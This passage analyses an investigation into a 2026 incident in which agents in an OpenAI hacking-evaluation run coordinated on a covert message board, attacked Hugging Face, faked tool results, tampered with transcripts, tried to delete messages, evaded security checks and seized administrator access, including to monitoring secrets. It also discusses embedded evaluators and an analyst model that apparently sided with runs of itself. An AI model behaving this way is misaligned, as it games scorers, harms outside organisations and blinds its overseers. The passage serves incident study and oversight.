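| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, which sets access for each assessment | The assessors, on terms agreed with OpenAI |
| Audit required by law | The legislature | The company, within limits set by the law | Depends on the law |
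| Aviation accident investigation | A government | Government investigators | Government investigators |

METR used the third route for its report documenting 44 incidents. Four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one. It could also compare the four companies, which it cannot do when it investigates an incident at a single company.

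METR has also placed staff inside companies for short projects. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it published the results of a similar test, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Both tests uncovered new vulnerabilities. The second covered part of what the July agreement had excluded, because it examined how well OpenAI can catch its agents misbehaving. It could not show why nobody caught them during the incident.

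METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and published two reviews in October and November. Anthropic first makes its own case about the risks, and METR then criticises that case. This takes much less work than a new investigation, but the company's choice of evidence shapes the discussion from the start.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House that included independent evaluation.

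Anthropic acted on its pledge on October 15. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information this way.

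METR's publication terms with Anthropic are much better than those METR and Redwood had with OpenAI, which could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

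Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the top level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information than SecureBio does and can publish without approval. Anyone told that an outsider has reviewed an Anthropic model would therefore need to know the reviewer's level of access.

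Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs finds the comparison too generous. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He points out that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure.

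Krell is probably right that six people will miss things. Still, the three investigators at OpenAI spent a combined 18 working days on site. Six people can match that in three days and then stay longer. Bank examiners also work for a government, so the bank cannot send them home, a power METR would not gain by adding staff.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a further difficulty. Before METR's arrangement began, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators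 should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic lists financial and operational independence among its four conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. A consulting firm may have more staff than a nonprofit, but it could lose a client as well as its access if it writes something unwelcome. METR does not risk losing a client, but it could still lose its access.

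### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI moved more slowly, publishing the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Security researchers often accept a similar delay so that attackers cannot exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay does little harm if it has a fixed deadline, but without one a company could hold back damaging findings for a long time.

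In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute could make staff more reluctant to give interviews, and investigators have few other ways to learn what to ask for.

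On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

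This gives outsiders some of the access that the summer investigation lacked. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see training data, source code, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. This could help them explain where a behaviour comes from, at least in models that OpenAI is training now.

Access to people is more restricted. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee with a complaint about OpenAI might not want.

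OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but says that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to keep its White House commitments and did not mention the promise. His criticism seems fair, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without being limited to a list and can follow a problem from one team to another, which is what an investigator most needs to do.

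METR now has people working with both companies, and by early October it was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests. It has more experience of this work than almost anyone. But if most outside knowledge of these companies comes through one nonprofit, others will struggle to notice what it misses, and a dispute with either company would cut off a lot of information at once.

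### Audits required by law, and the comparison with aviation

Every arrangement so far is voluntary, so the company can narrow or end it. Lawmakers can instead make audits compulsory, as Illinois does in its bill SB 315, so that a company cannot refuse one for fear of the result. But the company might still choose and pay the auditor, and it would still hold the records, so a lot depends on how a law handles those points. A routine audit also might not resolve the questions that come up after a particular incident.

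Lawsuits can also bring records into the open, because a court, unlike METR, can order a company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The case may reveal more about the wider pattern that OpenAI kept out of the summer investigation. But its purpose is to establish whether OpenAI broke the law, and a company defending itself in court has good reason to volunteer as little as possible.

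Critics of the OpenAI investigation often prefer aviation's model. Under an international convention, the duty to investigate an airliner crash falls first on the country where it happened, so the airline does not decide whether there will be an investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a government agency, investigates and can take custody of the wreckage and the flight recorders.

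The NTSB still depends on the companies for expertise. The airline and the manufacturer usually send specialists, who help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best. The companies can also submit their own view of the cause, but they do not take part in the NTSB's analysis or write its report, and they cannot stop it from publishing. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent another accident and does not assign legal blame. US law bars using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

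For an incident like the one in July, an agency of this kind would have chosen the dates and questions itself. It could have examined the agents' activity into the week after July 13, and its investigators would not have had to worry about being invited back. It could also have ordered OpenAI to preserve the internal research model for experiments.

Some features of aviation investigations would be harder to copy. Major accident investigations often take a year or more, but OpenAI began to release its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, eight weeks after the attack. Aircraft carry recorders built to regulators' standards, but the July transcripts did not include the time of each action. A new agency would need staff who understand these models, and most such people work for the companies.

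Trade secrets are an easier problem to handle, because aviation investigators also keep some evidence private. The NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings, so it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. The Board decides which parts are relevant, and the airline has no right to limit it to thirty excerpts.

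## How transcripts and messages become findings

OpenAI gave the three investigators far more text than they could read. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read one transcript and about 160 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents, which they call analysis agents, do most of the reading. Their findings are based largely on counts, samples and excerpts that these agents produced.

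### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

The main message board was in one part of Artifactory's cache. OpenAI's July 20 copy of that part held about 20 million files and folders. The investigators kept the 1,200,597 entries that began with two z's, because agents almost always began their messages that way. With an OpenAI researcher, they checked a random sample of the rest, which GPT-5.6 Sol drew. More than 90% of those other entries seemed to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks but did not look like deliberate messages.

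Analysis agents then wrote text patterns to sort the 1.2 million entries. One pattern labels entries that open with "zzASK" as questions. Agents had posted files in numbered pieces, so a program put the pieces in order, joined them and tried to open the result as a known type of file. This worked for 4,489 files. Another 1,366 were clearly files but had missing or damaged pieces.

| Kind of entry | Entries | What they amount to |
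|---|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 1,048,169 | 5,855 files |
| Messages and automated logs | 70,677 | 70,677 messages and logs |
| Unsorted | 81,751 | Probably a few hundred files and a few thousand messages |

Wijk and colleagues also give a lower figure of about 63,000 messages. This matches the 63,363 information, question and result messages from July 7 to 13, so it appears to leave out coordination messages and automated logs. Adding those and the week's files gives about 75,000, so the headline figure of "over 70,000 messages and files" is, if anything, slightly low.

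The patterns vary a lot in quality. An analysis agent could check each signed message against the sender's public key, so the count of 429 is fairly reliable. The pattern for trip-wire messages matched 351 entries, and the investigators expect most of these to be false positives. They also aren't fully confident that the analysis agents wrote every pattern as intended.

### How OpenAI selected the transcripts

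OpenAI collected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the hijacked sandbox at Modal. A search like this tends to find what the company already knows about, so it could easily have missed an agent that spent the week working on fake transcripts and had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

In a later, simpler search, OpenAI collected all of the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's address followed by a name starting with "z". It found 1,196, with 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

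The two sets overlapped and together contain about 1,300 transcripts, so roughly 100 of the first 285 did not match the later search. A few of the transcripts behind the percentages may therefore come from agents that never accessed the main board.

### The twelve classifier sweeps

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and most of these transcripts filled many windows. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every window of every transcript, looking for one kind of behaviour. It listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them, and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

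An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, sometimes sent further agents to read whole transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators worked from these write-ups and checked excerpts by hand where they could. They did not use all twelve sweeps equally:

| Behaviour | What came of the sweep |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents |
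| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Attempts, but no known success |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | Read quickly; no other major target except OpenAI |
| Large joint projects | Mostly unread |
| Team structures | Mostly unread |
| Helping other agents | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | A few examples |
| Evading security checks | Mostly unread; published examples come from the earlier 285 transcripts |
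| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, and at least 96 transcripts with false tool results |
| Manipulating the chain of thought | None found |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it |

The investigators did not have time to read most of the results from three of the sweeps, so the report may leave out important behaviour that GPT-5.6 Sol had already marked. A sweep can also miss things within its own subject. For example, the investigators learned that agents were writing to each other in the property fields of cache entries from the sweep for deleted messages, not from the sweep for other channels.

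To follow the large projects, the investigators needed to know who had read each message as well as who had written it. For each context window, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important messages the agent read and acted on. The investigators matched the two lists, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the messages by project.

The resulting database had about 110,000 messages, roughly 50% more than the board contained. Wijk and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long, and partly to duplicates. They think the database is still reasonably representative. If so, it shows fairly well which projects were busiest at a given time, but not how many messages each project produced. They did this work at the last minute and could not check exactly how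 much context GPT-5.6 Terra had seen.

The ranking of messages by importance comes from the same database. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each agent's reaction to a message from 1 to 5, and the investigators squared the scores, so one reaction scored 5 counts as much as 25 reactions scored 1. A different weighting could easily rank another message first.

### Putting times on the agents' actions

The transcripts came with approximate start and end times but no time for each action, and OpenAI said it could not recover the action times quickly enough. The investigators instead looked for points where an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a web server's reply. They estimated the times in between by assuming every step took equally long.

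Suppose an agent sees the time 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. The method puts step 120 at 10:10. But if the first command after step 100 ran for 20 minutes and the other steps shared the remaining ten evenly, the agent reached step 120 at about 10:23.

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes of the true time. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by only about 20 minutes.

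This test makes the method look better than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, so hiding one usually leaves others close by. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read off a clock were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to reveal a rare large error, and the investigators accept that some times could be hours out, especially near the beginning or end of a transcript.

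Timing errors of a few minutes do not matter for the main story, in which the important events are hours apart, but they matter more for claims about who did something first. At least three agents seem to have produced false tool results shortly before GSTX[big] did, but Wijk and colleagues say the times could be wrong. Another apparent case came before the board existed, and they now think it was a mistake.

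### Testing whether transcripts were missing

A missing transcript is hard to notice from the other transcripts alone. The board provided a separate check, because an agent whose transcript was missing would still have left its messages there.

The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from July 7 to 13, leaving out files, and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the action that posted each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it identified only the agent that posted the message or an agent whose script had posted it. It could not find who had written the last one.

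In their table of these results, Wijk and colleagues list seven messages in the middle group instead of six, so the rows add up to 101 in both the PDF and the web version. They may have counted one message twice. A footnote describes a message that a background script posted hours after its agent's transcript ended, and that message would fit two of the rows. The extra message makes little difference to the results.

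The size of the sample matters more:

| Question | Result | 95% interval | Wording in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the writer among the transcripts? | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to nearly 100% | "well over 95%" |
| Is the action that posted the message there too? | 93 of 100 | 86% to 97% | "a bit over 90%" |

If the true share of messages with a known writer were 95%, a sample of 100 would include 99 or more such messages only about 4% of the time. The sample is therefore good evidence for "over 95%". It is weaker evidence for "well over", though 99% is the best single estimate. If the investigators had traced 1,000 messages at the same success rate, the interval would have been about 98.2% to 99.5%.

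The second row is lower because the transcripts have gaps. When a container reset, the transcript lost its most recent activity. Two of the 100 messages came from such a gap. Three others appeared on the board 30 minutes to 3.5 hours after their agents' transcripts ended, so OpenAI's copies of those transcripts were probably cut short. The investigators used a separate method to estimate that resets had removed about 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

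These gaps don't fall evenly across a run. A transcript that stops early is missing the part where the agent would have submitted its answer. This is one reason so little is known about how many agents submitted a flag they had computed.

The 99% is also a share of messages, not agents. An agent that wrote 500 messages was 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as an agent that wrote one, and an agent that only read the board could not appear at all. OpenAI's text search should have found most of the agents that only read, but tracing messages cannot confirm this.

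The test also covers only the main board, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory. The investigators think this estimate fits what they saw but did not check it carefully. If the share is exactly 95%, and the transcripts contain the matching action for 93% of that communication, then the transcripts cover about 88% of what agents wrote to one another on Artifactory. Some agents also shared files through outside services or Hugging Face datasets, but Wijk and colleagues believe this was a small minority of the total.

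### What more transcripts changed

The investigators had run a rougher version of this test in early August, when they had only the 285 transcripts. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. With a sample of only 15, the 95% interval for the share of messages whose writers could be found is about 4% to 48% for three and 16% to 68% for six, so we can conclude little from either result except that a lot was probably missing.

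OpenAI then took 2,000 random messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to the transcripts. Some matches had probably been missed, so the investigators estimated the true share at roughly 30%. They had therefore written their second draft without the transcripts behind about 70% of the messages about the attack.

The fuller set let the investigators correct several things. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of some large project, and learned only on the third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether a handle on the board always meant the same agent. Once they could trace nearly any message to its writer, they were confident that it usually did. Without this, they could not have followed PHASEONE[big]'s assignments from one agent to another.

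Wijk and colleagues also found the false tool results on the third visit, though having more data may not fully explain why. If these results were as common in the first 285 transcripts as in the full set, about 20 of those transcripts would have contained some. Wijk and colleagues say their first search for deception missed this behaviour, and that they designed a separate sweep for it after coming across it in follow-up work. Investigators with every transcript could also have missed the false results if they had no reason to suspect them.

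A few published findings still depend on the smaller set because the investigators didn't have time to repeat all their earlier work.

### What the percentages are percentages of

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that week, and the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts. Nearly all of these were in the sample because the agent had used the board, usually after getting stuck. The percentages therefore apply to agents that were already more likely than most to misbehave.

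The 96 transcripts with false tool results are about 7% of the 1,300 searched. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and none of the other transcripts contained false results, the share would be about 0.5%. Nobody outside OpenAI has searched those other transcripts, so the true share is unknown. Neither percentage measures how often false tool results occur in ordinary work.

The participation rate among board users also depends on which agents are counted. About 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face, compared with more than 90% of the 533 that were already established on the board. Since at least 480 of the 700 came from that established group, at most 220 of the other 670 or so joined, or about a third. Many of those 670 had probably stopped before the attack began or found the board only after it had died down. The 90% figure is the better guide to what agents did when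 they had a real chance to take part.

Most of the percentages are also weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two models available to the public. It produced about 10% of the transcripts in the later search, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Its agents may have written less, stopped sooner or joined the attack less often. The report gives no separate percentages for the two models. Its 122 Sol transcripts would be enough to calculate rough ones, which would be more useful to Sol's customers than the combined figures.

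### What it means to find nothing

Some of the most important findings are that something did not happen. The strength of the evidence for such a finding depends on how many transcripts the investigators searched.

If a share p of agents behaved in a certain way, the chance that n random transcripts contain no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 26% and n at 10, this is 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 5%. So if ten transcripts show nothing, one can be fairly confident that the true share is below 26%, as long as the search would have caught every case. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles:

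| Transcripts with no example | Limit if the search catches every case | Limit if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 1,300 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The finding that no agent thought hacking Hugging Face was part of its task comes from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Even if a search of 30 transcripts missed nothing, as many as one agent in ten could have believed this, or about 70 of the 700 attackers. The samples also came from the 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked for signs of the break-in, so this one-in-ten limit strictly applies only to those. Many agents wrote that they were out of bounds, but the evidence does not show that every agent knew it was.

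By contrast, the investigators searched all 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to fool the scorer by manipulating their chain of thought, and found none. Sampling error is hardly a concern because the set is nearly complete. The strength of the finding depends on whether GPT-5.6 Sol would recognise such an attempt. If it catches half of the cases, there can be only a handful, but if it cannot recognise them at all, the search is no evidence that they are rare.

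AISI estimated how much its cheating monitor missed, but Wijk and colleagues published no measured error rate for any of their sweeps. They may not have had time to produce one in six days on site, but an error rate would have made every count in the report easier to interpret.

### When the record itself is false

A transcript is normally the best evidence of what an agent did. But in at least 96 of these transcripts, the agent had tampered with its tools so that some recorded results were false.

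This count is a lower bound because the sweep missed some known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841. It probably missed them because the tampering was complicated and often happened in background processes, which were hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow. Gaps in the transcripts may have hidden other cases. If the sweep caught two-thirds of the cases, for example, the real total would be 144, or about 11% of the transcripts.

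The false results that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, so they probably did not mislead the investigators about the main events. The agents also had to take some visible steps to set up the tampering, so a careful reader can often tell where a transcript becomes unreliable.

Tampering that leaves no trace is a more serious worry. Wijk and colleagues argue that tampering that erases its own evidence is far more advanced than the crude tests they saw, so they would expect to have found some attempts in between. They also saw no message on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search thoroughly. The argument is fairly strong because agents shared nearly everything they learned and developed these techniques together over several days. It is weaker for an agent that worked alone. It also doesn't rule out an agent that triggered a reset on purpose, because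 the reset would have wiped the evidence from its transcript.

The record of the board has a similar weakness, because agents could in principle have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on July 20. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster of machines that ran Artifactory by July 19. In the transcripts, the investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the agents that later gained administrator permissions. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board much, partly because the agents had little reason to. This seems right, since the agents had left a lot of evidence against themselves on the board for days.

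Investigators can also check the transcripts and the board against each other. To hide an action completely, an agent would have had to falsify its own transcript, remove its messages, and remove any sign of the action from the transcripts of agents that had read those messages. That would be very difficult for something like the attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents discussed, but much easier for something one agent did without telling anyone.

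### GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to study an incident in which other runs of the same model took part. They describe three problems with this, starting with ordinary mistakes.

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting, it found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims were wrong. The investigators expect that there are other errors they haven't caught.

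Checking the work was slow because the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Excerpts from the board or from an agent's reasoning made little sense without a lot of context, so the investigators often had to rely on the analysis agents' accounts of what had happened. METR had already found in its study of four AI companies that agents were much weaker at work requiring strategic judgement or an understanding of an adversary, and deciding whether another agent is deceiving someone requires both.

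GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In the clearest example, an agent had used stolen credentials to make a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, which it passed off as network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it. Those agents were also taking part in the attack, so their approval did not excuse the behaviour.

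Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the agents look more innocent than they were, and perhaps also more impressive and better organised. It probably affects some of their findings more than others. The count of about 700 attackers is fairly reliable, because joining the attack involved concrete actions that are hard to describe as anything else. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much less reliable, because it depends on how a model judged the agents' motives, and that model tended to interpret motives favourably.

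GPT-5.6 Sol might also have misled the investigators on purpose. Runs of the same model had worked with other agents on things they knew were forbidden, and reading the transcripts could have made an analysis agent more likely to side with them. The investigators noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. Still, deliberate deception seems less likely than mistakes to have distorted the report, because the investigators caught quite a few mistakes and the analysis agents found plenty of material that reflects badly on their own model.

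The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol anyway because they could not have studied this much text in the time they had without AI. Changing its instructions improved its work somewhat. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, and say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

Investigators could improve the most sensitive sweeps, such as those for deceiving and alerting humans, by repeating them with another company's model. That model would also make mistakes, but it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases, and people could focus on the cases where the two disagreed. OpenAI might object to sending its models' raw reasoning to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would avoid this, though that model would probably be less accurate.

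## Reading the independent report beside the companies' reports

The investigators published no error rates for their searches, so readers who want to check the findings have to compare them with the two other accounts of the same week. OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the investigators' report, and Hugging Face had published a reconstruction of the attack about a month earlier. Each company had records that the other lacked, but the three accounts are not fully independent.

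### Two reports on one incident

Forlini puts the METR and Redwood report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37, but the shorter one covers a longer period and more questions:

| Question | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13, with nearly all data from July 7 or later | April 20 to July 29 |
| Models | The internal research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | The same two in the attack on Hugging Face, and a third inside OpenAI's own systems on July 19 |
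| Number of agents | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | No total |
| Main motive | Learning how the scorer worked | Finding solutions |
| Damage | Little detail, partly from the companies' timelines | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories copied, OpenAI's own systems compromised |
| Causes | Impossible tasks, large budgets and the message board; training out of scope | Much the same, plus behaviour that training had rewarded |
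| Response | Out of scope | Containment from July 19, and a plan for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response |

A statement that appears in both reports may have a single origin, so neither report confirms the other where they agree. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They also took some technical details of the attack from timelines that OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published. OpenAI commented on several of the investigators' drafts and says the outside assessment informed its own analysis.

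OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings. OpenAI does not say which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any of them.

### What OpenAI reports from before July 7

The message boards go back to May, when OpenAI was training models on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On May 8, according to OpenAI, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials, so they did not have to break into anything.

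OpenAI starts its narrative on May 8, but its table of events lists an agent writing a file to Artifactory on April 20, so the practice may be somewhat older.

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, found the cheating on ordinary tasks more worrying than cheating on hacking tasks because it suggests a deeper problem. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) quotes him comparing it to a pupil who cheats in every class instead of just one. The outside investigators could not have found these cases because OpenAI had excluded May from their scope.

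OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop what was happening. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. That day, some of them found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used Hugging Face to host a relay for their web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and saw an agent using the message board.

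On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic brought Artifactory down on July 4.

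Responders then discovered that agents had administrator-level control of Artifactory. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about, and let the evaluations restart on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Other staff had known about the board since late May, but the information seems not to have reached those leaders.

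This is probably the most embarrassing part of either report, and only OpenAI could have supplied it.

The two reports together also show that the rebuild's new barrier lasted a day at most once the tests resumed. The earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received begin at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. OpenAI records an agent reaching a public website about three hours later, at 00:06 on July 8. Other runs may have started earlier on July 7, so the barrier may have lasted longer than three hours.

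### The damage, and the events after July 13

OpenAI gives much more detail on the damage. Besides running code on 41 Hugging Face servers, agents took full control of at least one production machine and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, code repositories and messaging platform. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

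OpenAI's report is also more useful to customers of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it lists that model's actions separately. One Sol agent repeated another agent's exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system blocked its attempts to go much further. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows from a dataset of model evaluations. OpenAI attributes the main series of break-ins to the internal research model. This is consistent with the investigators' finding that Sol accounted for a small share of the activity, though Sol's actions show that the public model was capable of taking part.

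The events of July 19 came too late for the outside report. That day, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Agents went on to do the following, according to OpenAI's table of events:

| Time (UTC) | Event on July 19 |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal credentials and use them to read 956 secrets, some of them for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool |
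| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine underneath Artifactory |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent captures a flag by exploiting its target |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the runs |

OpenAI writes that it stopped the runs shortly after investigating the alert. That may be accurate, but the first attempt to stop them came five and a half hours after the alert, and during that time agents did nearly all the damage listed for that day.

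A third model, an unreleased relative of GPT-6 Astra, did some of this. Its agents found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to get administrator access again. The investigators were right to name two models for the attack on Hugging Face, but the whole incident also involved this third model.

On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI had told the investigators that one part of Artifactory carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages there up to July 13. OpenAI does not say when agents began using the 311 repositories, so it is unclear how consistent the two figures are. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model on July 25.

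### What only the outsiders report

Insurance Journal points out that OpenAI did not say how many agents took part. The figures of 1,200 and 700 come from the outside report, as does nearly everything the public knows about how agents divided the work, pressed one another to take risks, and reasoned about rules they knew they were breaking. OpenAI quotes a short note from May, but it describes the July message board in a few paragraphs and quotes none of its messages.

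Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents, along with any code. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that a company can use as they are or rewrite, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompts. The wording affects how much of the behaviour one can blame on the models. The independent investigators supply some of the missing information by summarising the rule about using only the specified vulnerability, but a summary cannot show whether OpenAI also told the agents anything about the internet, other agents, or what to do if a task was impossible.

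Both reports conclude that the agents mostly tried to fool automated scorers. OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked whether that meant there had been some attempts. The outside report does not settle this, because its clearest examples of deceiving people involve Hugging Face's staff.

### Fourteen credentials or two

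Both reports describe an agent that found Hugging Face credentials on the morning of July 10 and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials and gives the time as 09:41 UTC. Wijk and colleagues count two, at around 09:40, but this is almost certainly the same find.

OpenAI's table lists all 14 credentials as valid, and OpenAI says the agent confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face before it posted the credentials. This conflicts with the obvious explanation for the different counts, that the agent found 14 credentials and only two worked. The agent's reasoning, which the investigators quote, mentions "multiple accounts" and so fits either number.

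The investigators may have counted only the credentials that the agent tested or posted first. They added this anecdote while away from OpenAI's offices, when they could not consult the transcript. If both figures are meant to cover every credential the agent found, one is wrong, and the figure of two is more likely to be the mistake. Hugging Face could probably settle this from its records. The exact number matters little here, since one account that could upload datasets would probably have been enough to begin the attack.

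### Solutions or the scorer

The more important disagreement is about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats Hugging Face as an example. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents already had the answers and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer.

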